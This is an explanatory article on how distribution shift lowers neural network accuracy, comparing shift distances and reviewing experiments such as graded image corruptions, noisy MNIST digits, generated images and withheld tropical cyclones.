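# How distribution shift lowers the accuracy of neural networks, and whether the loss can be predicted from the size of the shift

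## What distribution shift is and how its size is measured

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of its training data, the source, and that of the data people later use it on, the target. A network that classifies X-rays accurately at the hospital that supplied its training images may be less accurate at a second hospital, where the machines and patients differ. The second hospital usually has plenty of X-rays but few confirmed diagnoses, so it cannot count the network's mistakes directly, but it can measure how far its images differ from the training images. How well that difference predicts accuracy depends on how the hospital measures it and on what counts as a prediction.

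### Accuracy on held-out data

Developers estimate a classifier's accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled examples that they set aside before training. The share it gets right estimates the share it would get right on all data from the same source. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats this as estimating a mean from a sample. If the true error rate is ε and the test set has n examples, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)/n), which never exceeds √(0.25/n). About 2,500 examples therefore bring one standard deviation down to one percentage point, and 10,000 bring two standard deviations (roughly 95% confidence) within the same margin. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any finite sample and not only in the limit of large ones, requires about 15,000. These calculations also assume that nobody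 chose the classifier by its score on the same test set. If developers try twenty classifiers on one test set, they may well find one that scored high by luck.

All of this concerns sampling error and assumes that the test examples are drawn at random from the population on which the network will be used. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that the correlations that held during training will reappear unchanged at test time only under this condition. If the network is used on a different population, the formula still gives a narrow interval, but around the wrong accuracy, and a million more held-out source examples would only make it narrower. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on fresh source data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on target data. The accuracy drop is the first minus the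 second, in percentage points.

### What can change

The source distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of input x occurring with label y, and q(x, y) gives the same probability in the target. We can factor p(x, y) as p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), and q(x, y) in the same ways. The common types of shift differ in which factor changes between source and target.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), while the right answer for a given input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the same textbook, gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons of the same animals. A Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives the most probable class for every input, loses accuracy under such a shift only if the new inputs are inherently harder to classify. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that any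 lesser classifier can underperform. A trained network only approximates the right answers, its mistakes cluster in some regions of the input space, and the target distribution may have more inputs in those regions than the source did.

Label shift is a change in class frequencies, from p(y) to q(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, flu is more common in winter, but its symptoms are the same year-round. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones. Its overall accuracy is 92.5% when a tenth of the patients are ill and 82.5% when half are, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged.

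In concept shift, the correct label for an input changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so the same bottle has different correct labels in different regions. In an extreme case, the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that cats are labeled as dogs and dogs as cats. A classifier with 95% accuracy then has 5%. Nobody could detect this from the inputs, because p(x) = q(x) and any distance between the two input distributions is zero. Any argument that uses the size of an input shift to put a limit on the accuracy drop therefore needs some assumption that the correct labels stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) similarly calls concept shift the hardest type for any learned model, because no procedure can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

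The types of shift are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Label shift also changes p(y|x) wherever classes overlap. For example, a cough is more likely to be flu in January than in July, even though the definition of flu stays the same. Terminology also varies. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses "concept shift" only for cases in which the frequencies of the inputs, or of the classes, stay fixed. Real shifts also mix the types. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms, which violates both the covariate shift and label shift assumptions.

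They propose calling a shift harmful if it lowers the model's accuracy and benign if it does not. To make this testable, they fix a tolerance in advance and call a shift harmful only if the model's risk (its expected loss, such as its error rate) is higher on the target than on the source by more than that tolerance. One of their benign examples is a large label shift. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in the plane, with centres four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The dividing line that is optimal for the source slightly favours the class that was common there, but it loses only about one percentage point of accuracy on the target because few examples lie near the line. Given enough data, a statistical test for any difference between source and target would still detect this shift. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues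 (2026) likewise criticise tests that look only at the inputs for being sensitive to changes that do not worsen the model's performance.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier normally outputs a probability for each class. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, and calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition in which a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1, exactly the share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p is correct. The average confidence of a perfectly calibrated model therefore equals its accuracy.

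Calibration generally does not hold under distribution shift. If it did, a network's average confidence on the unlabelled target data would match its accuracy there. But a network can be well calibrated on the source and overconfident on the target, and the overconfidence cannot be detected without labels. Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence overestimated accuracy on image collections that differed from the training set.

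### The distances

The size of a shift is the value of a specified distance between the source and target distributions, and the literature contains many such distances. Below, P is the source distribution, with density p, and Q is the target distribution, with density q.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

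It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same input. If two distributions don't overlap, it stays at 1 however far apart they are.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the information lost when one distribution stands in for the other:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is not symmetric. For two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2, it is 0.32 if P is the narrower one and 0.81 if P is the wider one. It is infinite if P produces inputs that Q never does.

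The Wasserstein distance treats the two distributions as piles of earth and asks for the cheapest way to reshape one into the other, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels:

W(P, Q) = the minimum, over all transport plans, of the average of |x − y|

Here x is where a grain starts and y is where it ends. Finding the true minimum takes a lot of computation when inputs have many dimensions, so researchers approximate it. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound datasets, computes the distance separately for each feature and averages the results. That average ignores how features depend on one another. It would be zero for two datasets in which each feature has the same distribution, even if the features were positively correlated in one dataset and negatively correlated in the other.

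The Fréchet distance summarises each dataset by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its features, and compares the summaries:

FD(P, Q) = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for source and target, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) explains that the formula gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance (the version based on squared travel distance) between two Gaussians fitted to the data. The result is a single number that shows that two distributions differ but not where. It does not detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged.

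Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two inputs are. If inputs from the same dataset resemble one another more than they resemble inputs from the other dataset, the distributions differ:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

with x and x′ drawn from the source and y and y′ from the target. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) adds the condition under which zero really means "identical": the kernel has to be of a kind that mathematicians call characteristic. The choice matters in practice. Guillory and colleagues compute MMD as the plain distance between the two average feature vectors, and that version misses any shift that leaves the averages in place.

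Another way to measure shift is to train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than chance on examples it has not seen, it cannot detect a difference between the two datasets. One common score is the AUC, the probability that the discriminator gives a random target example a higher "target" score than a random source example. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Another is the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2 × error), which runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. Both scores depend on the discriminator as well as the data, so a weak discriminator can give a low score even when the shift is large.

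Last comes the mean distance from each target example to its nearest training example. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, define the intensity of a shift as the share of the target's support (the region where it produces inputs) that lies outside the source's. Nobody can compute that from a finite sample of images, so as a stand-in they use

(1/M) Σ min d(x, y)

where the sum runs over the M target examples x, the minimum over the training examples y, and d is any distance between two inputs.

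Total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Wasserstein distance, MMD, the discriminator and the nearest-neighbour distance can all be applied to raw inputs, and Friedman and Chowers measure theirs between images. But raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison for most purposes, because moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value while the content stays the same. Researchers therefore often pass both datasets through a trained network and compare its internal features, usually the activations of the penultimate layer. The Fréchet distance in its usual form requires this. The features may come from a separate, standard network or from the model whose accuracy is in doubt. Guillory and colleagues use the model itself for all their distances, so the same pair of datasets has a different shift size for each model. When they pooled a dozen models, the Fréchet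 distance and MMD had almost no visible relation to the accuracy drop, but the relation was much stronger within a single model.

### One shift, several sizes

The distances give different values even in a simple case. Let the source be N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target N(1,1), the same curve moved one unit to the right. The two curves cross at 0.5, and the total variation is 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 0.38, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is half the squared difference in means, or 0.5. The optimal transport plan moves every point one unit, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The best possible discriminator scores larger values as more likely to come from the target, and its AUC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. The measures also grow at different rates as the target moves further away.

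| Measure | Target N(1,1) | Target N(2,1) | Target N(4,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fréchet distance | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| AUC of the best discriminator | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.998 |

The table omits the nearest-neighbour distance because it has no fixed value here. It shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, since samples from N(0,1) eventually fall close to every point. Switching the data from centimetres to millimetres multiplies the Wasserstein distance by ten and the Fréchet distance by a hundred, but doesn't change total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence or AUC. The claim that accuracy falls in a straight line as the shift grows is incomplete unless the distance is specified, because a straight line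 against the Wasserstein distance is a curve against the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

This shift can lower one classifier's accuracy and raise another's, even though every entry in the first column of the table is the same for both. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for every x above 1.5, but the network has learned a threshold of 2. It errs only between 1.5 and 2, where 4.4% of the source and 15.0% of the target lie, so its accuracy falls from 95.6% on the source to 85.0% on the target. If the true threshold is instead −1.5 and the learned one is −2, accuracy on the source is again 95.6%, but it rises to 99.5% on the target because less of the target lies where the network errs.

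### What "predictable" can mean

The claim that accuracy is predictable from the size of the shift can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim may be a worst-case guarantee that, for every classifier meeting certain assumptions, the accuracy drop is at most some function of the distance. For instance, if the right answer for each input stays the same, no classifier can lose more than 38 points in the shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1), because the total variation between them is 0.38. Such a bound can be true but still be a poor forecast of the actual change, as it is for the network above, which lost 10.6 points, and its twin, which gained 3.9.

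The claim that the size of a shift predicts the loss in accuracy may be about a single model under one kind of shift. Friedman and Chowers fit lines of accuracy drop against nearest-neighbour distance and report that accuracy declines roughly linearly for many models. They needed labels at several shift sizes to fit each line, and the slope differed from model to model.

A much more ambitious claim is that one curve serves all shifts, so that a given distance means the same drop in accuracy whatever has changed. A general threshold, one value of one distance that separates acceptable from unacceptable accuracy for every model and every kind of shift, would require something close to this. The two cuts show that the claim is false as an exact law. It could still hold roughly for the shifts that people actually meet, but a result from Guillory and colleagues is discouraging. For each model,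 they fitted a line from the Fréchet distance to the accuracy drop on artificially corrupted images (noise, fog, compression and the like). The resulting estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.8 points on other artificial corruptions and 11.3 points on new image collections, such as sketches and video frames.

Under the remaining claim, the estimate can also use the model's outputs on the target data. In the same experiment, Guillory and colleagues replaced the Fréchet distance with the difference between the model's average confidence on source and on target, and the average error on the new collections fell to 5.0 points. This improvement gives little support to the idea that distance alone determines accuracy, because the fall in a network's confidence depends on the network as much as on the data. The confidence difference also cannot detect flipped labels when the inputs are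 unchanged, because a network computes its confidence from the inputs.

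## Experiments that increase the shift step by step

Researchers can measure how accuracy depends on shift size most directly by creating the shift themselves. They train a network once, alter the test images a little more at each step, and record the accuracy. The original labels still apply, since a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the researchers can count every mistake. Some of the resulting accuracy curves are close to straight lines, while others stay almost flat for several steps and then drop thirty percentage points in a single step.

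### Image corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) established this approach in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* with a test collection named ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of one test set. Developers are supposed to train only on ordinary images, so that the corruptions are new to the network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the work, found that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones.

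The five severities rank the strength of each corruption, but they are not comparable across corruptions. Severity 3 of fog is worse than severity 2 of fog, but not necessarily as bad as severity 3 of noise. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representations, tested CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, on these corruptions. Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, while shot noise, the grain of photographs taken in poor light, did so only from severity 4. The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. An image may then contain too little information for anyone to find the right answer, so the assumption that this answer stays the same becomes doubtful.

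Researchers often average the results over the severities, which hides how accuracy changes as the shift grows. Suppose one network scores 90%, 88%, 80%, 40% and 12% at the five severities, and another scores 82%, 72%, 62%, 52% and 42%. Both average 62%, but the first is more accurate up to severity 3 and much less accurate at severity 5, where it scores 12% and the second scores 42%.

### Noisy digits

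In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) criticised existing benchmarks for testing each kind of shift at one fixed strength, or for reporting only the total over several strengths. They built datasets that increase the shift in many small steps. The simplest uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation that rises by 0.08 per level to 0.8 at level 10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with level-1 noise, then tested them on 10,000 digits at every level.

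Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with about 370,000 parameters and a much larger one, ResNet-50, with about 25 million. They used ordinary risk minimisation, which makes the average loss on the training data as small as possible, as well as more than twenty methods that other researchers had designed to make networks generalise better to new data. For each method they trained 20 networks with different settings and starting weights. They then picked the three most accurate at level 4 and looked at how accurate these were at levels 5 and 6.

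| Training method | Small network: levels 4, 5, 6 | ResNet-50: levels 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk minimisation | 77.8%, 47.7%, 26.5% | 97.4%, 84.0%, 54.8% |
| Mixup (trains on blends of images) | 93.2%, 84.1%, 69.2% | 85.4%, 49.2%, 26.6% |
| VREx (evens out the loss across training sets) | 90.1%, 74.3%, 53.4% | 64.6%, 32.1%, 17.4% |
| Spectral decoupling (penalises large outputs) | 81.7%, 57.7%, 35.7% | 97.8%, 92.4%, 76.5% |

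Between levels 4 and 5 the noise rises from 0.32 to 0.40, a change that is hard to see. The small network with ordinary training loses 30 points of accuracy over that step. ResNet-50 loses 13 points over the same step and another 29 over the next, so the larger network also fails, but at a higher noise level. No training method is best in general. Mixup helps the small network a great deal, but ResNet-50 does much worse with it than with ordinary training.

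Accuracy also fell sharply when Li and colleagues selected the ordinarily trained networks by their accuracy on clean digits rather than at level 4. The averages from level 0 to level 6 were 99.4%, 98.7%, 97.3%, 82.7%, 48.4%, 22.0% and 12.9%. From level 7 onwards accuracy stayed near 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The fall is therefore not mainly a result of choosing networks for their accuracy at level 4, which makes them look unusually good at that level. The first two steps each lowered accuracy by about one point, while the fourth lowered it by 34. A developer who tested only levels 0 to 2 and extended the line would have expected about 95% at level 4, roughly twice the true figure.

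Networks with nearly the same accuracy at the early levels can also differ widely at later ones. On clean digits, the selected networks' accuracies had a spread of 0.07 points around their average, but at level 4 the spread was almost 10 points. Even a developer who measured the noise perfectly would therefore be unsure of a particular network's accuracy without testing that network on noise this strong.

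Li and colleagues looked for the cause with heat maps that mark which parts of an image most influence the prediction. The ordinarily trained network relied on small local details of the digits. A network trained with a method that held up better under heavy noise relied more on their overall shape. Local details are very good predictors of the digit but become useless once the noise covers them. This explanation implies that the curve has a breaking point whose position depends on the task and the kind of shift. The team also found a similar pattern in photographs that they made progressively darker and grainier.

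They also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks on both clean and strongly altered images and testing them on the levels in between. Networks that had trained on heavy noise could also handle light noise. But networks trained on upright and steeply rotated digits were not reliably better at small rotations than networks trained only on upright digits, and some were worse. With dark, grainy photographs, training on a medium level helped at milder levels, whereas training on the most extreme level lowered accuracy under mild shifts and even on clean photographs. The level of a shift is therefore a poor measure of distance from the training data when those data come from more than one level.

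Large-scale pretraining did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features, using clean digits. On clean digits it was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on digits. At level 1, with noise of just 0.08, the gap between the two widened by more than 40 points in favour of the network without pretraining. Under rotation, the pretrained networks were slightly worse at small and moderate angles but much better at large ones. The researchers suspect that CLIP's training data contained little Gaussian noise but many tilted objects. One weakness of the comparison is that the digit-only network could adjust all its weights to the task, while CLIP's stayed fixed. Adding mildly noisy digits to the linear classifier's training data sometimes helped pretrained networks considerably, which suggests that the features contained useful information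 that the classifier had not learned to use.

### Generated images

Friedman and Chowers, who measured shift by nearest-neighbour distance, found the most nearly linear declines in accuracy. To make shifted images that still look natural, they used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) and a class label into a picture. When the training and test images come from different regions of codes, the overlap between the regions controls the shift.

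The researchers constructed three kinds of shift. In the "overlap" shift, the codes for the training images come from one half of a sphere, and the test codes come from a half that they rotate further and further away. In the "extend" shift, the test region grows beyond the training half. In the "truncation" shift, the codes move away from the centre of the distribution, where the generator produces its most typical images. Truncation lowered accuracy most. In all three cases, the images looked much alike to the eye at every intensity, but all the classifiers lost accuracy.

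Their nearly straight lines come from the small images modelled on the CIFAR10 collection. The lines were less steep for networks trained with augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. Augmentation also raised accuracy before the shift, but the networks still lost about ten points between the training distribution and the shifted ones.

The slope depended on which kinds of images the training set included and on the type of network. Doubling the number of training images from the same half of the sphere made practically no difference to a small ResNet, but training it on images from the whole sphere removed the decline completely. Convolutional networks, whose design assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture, tended to lose less accuracy than networks without that assumption.

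Friedman and Chowers conclude that researchers may be able to quantify the accuracy drop in advance, to some degree. Their evidence supports this for shifts that one generator can produce, once someone has measured the slope. Their images stayed recognisable throughout, while the noise that Li and colleagues added eventually destroyed the digits. The two experiments may therefore cover different parts of similar curves.

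### Why some declines are straight and others are not

Simple arithmetic can produce both shapes. Suppose a network identifies animals with 95% accuracy in daytime images and 60% in night images, and only the share of night images changes. If w is that share, the accuracy is

95% × (1 − w) + 60% × w

This gives an accuracy of 91.5% with 10% night images and 70.5% with 70%. Each additional percentage point of night images lowers accuracy by the same 0.35 points, because the network's accuracy on each type of image stays constant and only the mix changes.

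In a changing mixture like this, source and target differ only in how much weight they give to day and night images, so total variation, the Wasserstein distance and MMD (without the square) also grow in proportion to the change in w. Moving from 10% to 70% night images lowers accuracy by 35 × 0.6 = 21 points, and the total variation would be 0.6 if no image could belong to both groups.

The overlap shift of Friedman and Chowers may work partly in this way. If codes were spread evenly over each half-sphere, rotating the test half by 30 degrees would put one sixth of the test codes outside the training half, and rotating it by 90 degrees would put half of them outside. If a network had one accuracy inside the training region and a lower one outside it, its overall accuracy would then fall linearly with the angle of rotation.

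The curve is different when every input becomes harder at once. Suppose each example has a score for how far it lies on the correct side of the network's decision boundary, so the network is right when the score is above zero. If the scores on the source follow N(2,1) and the shift lowers every score by s, accuracy is Φ(2 − s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution as before. Accuracy falls slowly while only a few examples are near the boundary, fastest as the bulk of them crosses it, and slowly again once most have crossed.

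| Movement towards the boundary (also the Wasserstein distance) | Accuracy | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0.68 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.87 | 4.5 |

Accuracy on the noisy digits follows this S-shape closely, except at the end. In the two-class model, accuracy can fall towards zero because examples that cross the boundary are misclassified. When noise erases a digit, the image no longer contains any information about its class, so accuracy levels off at 10%, the rate for random guessing.

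An S-shaped curve can also look straight. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the four accuracies become 74.8%, 63.1%, 50.0% and 36.9%, so accuracy falls by 12, 13 and 13 points over the three steps. The falls are similar because the examples lie at such different distances from the boundary that roughly the same number cross it at each step. A short stretch of any smooth curve looks straight too, so a nearly linear plot is weak evidence that the line will continue beyond the last measured point.

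The shape of the curve also depends on which distance is on the horizontal axis, even though the network, the data and the mistakes are the same. Against the Wasserstein distance, the accuracies in the table form an S-shaped curve. Against total variation, accuracy falls by 36, 114 and 186 points per unit of distance over the three steps, so the decline steepens. Against the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it falls by 27, 23 and 14 points per unit, so the decline appears to slow.

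For the same reason, the digits curve and the generated-image curve can be overlaid only after their axes are converted to the same unit. Li and colleagues count noise levels, while Friedman and Chowers measure distances between images. If an MNIST image with 784 pixels starts at a distance D from some training image, adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel increases the distance to about √(D² + 784σ²), ignoring the clipping of pixels at black and white. This distance grows very little while σ is small and almost in proportion to σ once σ is large. Plotting the digits curve against distance would therefore shorten its flat beginning and make the fall seem to come sooner.

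### Traffic lights and neurons

Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, argue for choosing a distance measure partly because performance declines linearly as that distance grows. They trained a network to control the traffic lights in a simulation of a real intersection in Orem, Utah, using traffic counts from one morning hour. They then tested it on traffic divided differently among the eight signal phases, the groups of movements that get a green light together.

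The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each dataset at or below x. Signal phases have no natural order, however, so a cumulative distribution over them depends on how one numbers them. The formula that Tonguz and Taschin give for traffic instead takes the largest difference in any single phase's share of the vehicles, which avoids that problem but is a different quantity.

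They measured travel time and throughput (the share of vehicles that got through the intersection in the hour) instead of accuracy. On average, an increase of 0.02 in the distance raised travel time by 42% and lowered throughput by 3.7%. They describe the relation as linear, but say it would not be if the shift were measured by the summed difference over all phases. They calculate that traffic at a distance of 0.02 differs from the training traffic by 12% in that sum, and that making the distance six times as large only doubles the difference.

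The figure of 0.02 is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about it. The paper describes the seven traffic splits in its largest experiment as running from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, but it reports the losses per 0.02 and plots distances only up to 0.12 in an appendix. If the steps were 0.1, the network is much less sensitive to the shift than the reported losses per 0.02 suggest.

The distance also ignores how many vehicles arrive, because it compares only shares. In four real hours from the same day, the number of vehicles varied as well as the distance. The average travel time was 74 seconds in the training hour and 221 seconds at a distance of 0.032. In two later hours, with nearly equal distances of 0.067 and 0.069, it was 315 and 635 seconds. In the simulations, 500 extra vehicles raised travel time by 76% with the split unchanged. A heavily loaded intersection would slow down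 under any controller, so not all of the extra travel time is a failure to generalise.

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared three distances on the same task. Neuroscientists predict how strongly neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to a picture by passing the picture through a trained image network and fitting a linear model from the network's features to each neuron's firing rate. Madan and colleagues recorded responses to 8,233 different pictures from seven macaques over 109 sessions. They held out, for example, the quarter of the pictures with the highest contrast or the strongest colours, fitted the model on the rest, and tested it on the held-out quarter.

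The score is the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for how consistently each neuron responds to the same picture. With the most extreme quarter held out, the models kept between 20% and 66% of the score they reached on ordinary test pictures. The lowest figure was for highly saturated pictures and the highest was for pictures at the high end of the colour-temperature scale, each with a different image network.

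To relate these losses to shift size, the team computed three measures: MMD, a score based on a discriminator, and the nearest-neighbour distance. The nearest-neighbour distance, calculated from the angle between the network's feature vectors, predicted performance best, with a rank correlation of −0.45 across all 15 ways of splitting the pictures. A rank correlation is −1 if a larger distance always goes with lower performance and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Squaring −0.45 gives 0.20, so the distance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank. It is useful for judging which of two splits is likely to lower performance more, but far too imprecise to predict a score.

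On a separate set of splits, which the team built by sorting pictures by their distance from a random starting picture, the correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.49. This is slightly weaker evidence, because the same kind of distance was used both to create the shift and to measure it. Still, the nearest-neighbour distance does well both here and in the work of Friedman and Chowers, which used quite different tasks. One reason may be that it depends on whether each test input has a similar example in the training set, whereas MMD compares the datasets as wholes.

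### A scale based on human mistakes

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) graded each image distortion by how much it confuses people, rather than by a distance between datasets. This puts blur, noise and low contrast on a common scale, which the severity levels in ImageNet-C do not. They used existing data from people who had sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The data covered 65 combinations of distortion and strength.

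For each combination they converted accuracy to a logit, the logarithm of the odds of being correct, and computed

Δ = (average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on clean pictures) / standard deviation on clean pictures

For example, an accuracy of 95% has a logit of 2.94, and 70% has a logit of 0.85. If people's logits on clean pictures varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, a distortion that lowered accuracy from 95% to 70% would score about −4.2. The logit stretches the scale near 100%, where a loss of a few points means mistakes are several times as frequent.

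The researchers used statistical clustering to divide the scores into four groups, which they named reference, near, far and extreme. People performed at chance in the extreme group. Most of the networks were more accurate than people in the reference group, and their accuracy broadly followed the human decline through the near and far groups. But when the researchers blurred pictures by filtering out fine detail, people often did better than the networks in the far group. Filtering out coarse detail or lowering contrast mostly left the earlier ranking in place.

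Which categories people confused depended more on how difficult the distortion was than on its type. The standardised difference was 0.60 for the difficulty group and 0.16 for the type of distortion. Two people also tended to fail on the same pictures more often than a person and a network did, even where accuracies were similar. Matching accuracy curves therefore do not show that networks and people find the same images hard. Networks trained on both images and text made the most human-like errors across the near and far groups. It is unclear which of the two main types of image-only network comes closer, because the paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other.

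A scale based on human accuracy helps to separate two kinds of failure. When a network fails, it has generalised badly if people can still recognise the object, but the information may be gone if people are guessing too. Each point on the scale requires human answers and correct labels, so a hospital cannot use it to measure how far its new X-rays are from the training set.

### What networks output far from their data

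Pixels can only range from black to white, which limits how far an altered image can be from the training images. Other inputs, such as prices or wind speeds, can fall far outside the training set's range, and mathematical results describe how some networks behave on such inputs.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Along any straight path away from the origin, each unit eventually either always passes on its input or always outputs zero, after which the network's output changes linearly with distance. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent becomes linear soon after the path leaves the training range. Such networks can extrapolate well if the true relation is linear, which the paper's experiments confirm.

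If the true relation curves, the error grows with distance from the training range. Suppose a network has learned y = x² perfectly for x between 0 and 2 and continues beyond 2 in a straight line with its slope at that point, 4. It predicts 8 instead of 9 at x = 3, 12 instead of 16 at x = 4, and 20 instead of 36 at x = 6. The error is (x − 2)², so doubling the distance from the training range quadruples it. This error can't be predicted from accuracy inside the range, because a network that had learned a truly linear relation would be just as accurate there and would remain accurate outside it.

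In a classifier, linear extrapolation makes confidence rise. The network computes one number per class, and its confidence depends on the gaps between them. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%. When the numbers follow straight lines with different slopes, the gap grows without limit, and confidence approaches 100% on inputs unlike any in the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) traces this theorem to earlier work on ReLU networks and warns against applying it to other units without checking. In the paper's measurements, the output of a network of GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side and rises on the other. Networks of tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1, level off at a constant, as *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation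 in Neural Networks* (2022) notes.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) proposes that under realistic shifts too, a network's predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is described as the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10% for each, so confidence falls as the shift grows. For a network that predicts a quantity and trains on squared error, that answer is the average of the training values.

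The two accounts make opposite predictions about confidence, but they can both be true. The ReLU theorem applies to inputs that keep moving in one direction without limit. Blur and noise change an image differently, often moving it towards inputs that only weakly activate the network's learned features. Accuracy on the noisy digits settles at 10%, which is consistent with the network reverting to a constant prediction, but random guessing would give the same accuracy. The accuracy of a constant prediction depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of patients are healthy, a network that always predicts "healthy" will be right for 90% of patients, however unfamiliar their scans are.

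### Withholding the strongest cyclones

In weather forecasting, researchers can test extrapolation on a shift that matters by removing known extreme events from the training data and checking whether the network can still forecast such events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

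They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained one version on the complete record and another on the record without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. For other versions, they removed these storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested how well each version forecast real Category 5 storms.

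The versions were about equally accurate on global weather as a whole. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, so it failed to extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. The versions trained without strong cyclones in just one basin had some skill with Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they generalized from strong storms elsewhere.

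Newer models do better on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which responds to concerns raised by this and similar work, tested three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of them are in operational use, and their advantage over a leading physics-based forecasting system was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This result doesn't show whether the models can extrapolate, because their training records include severe storms.

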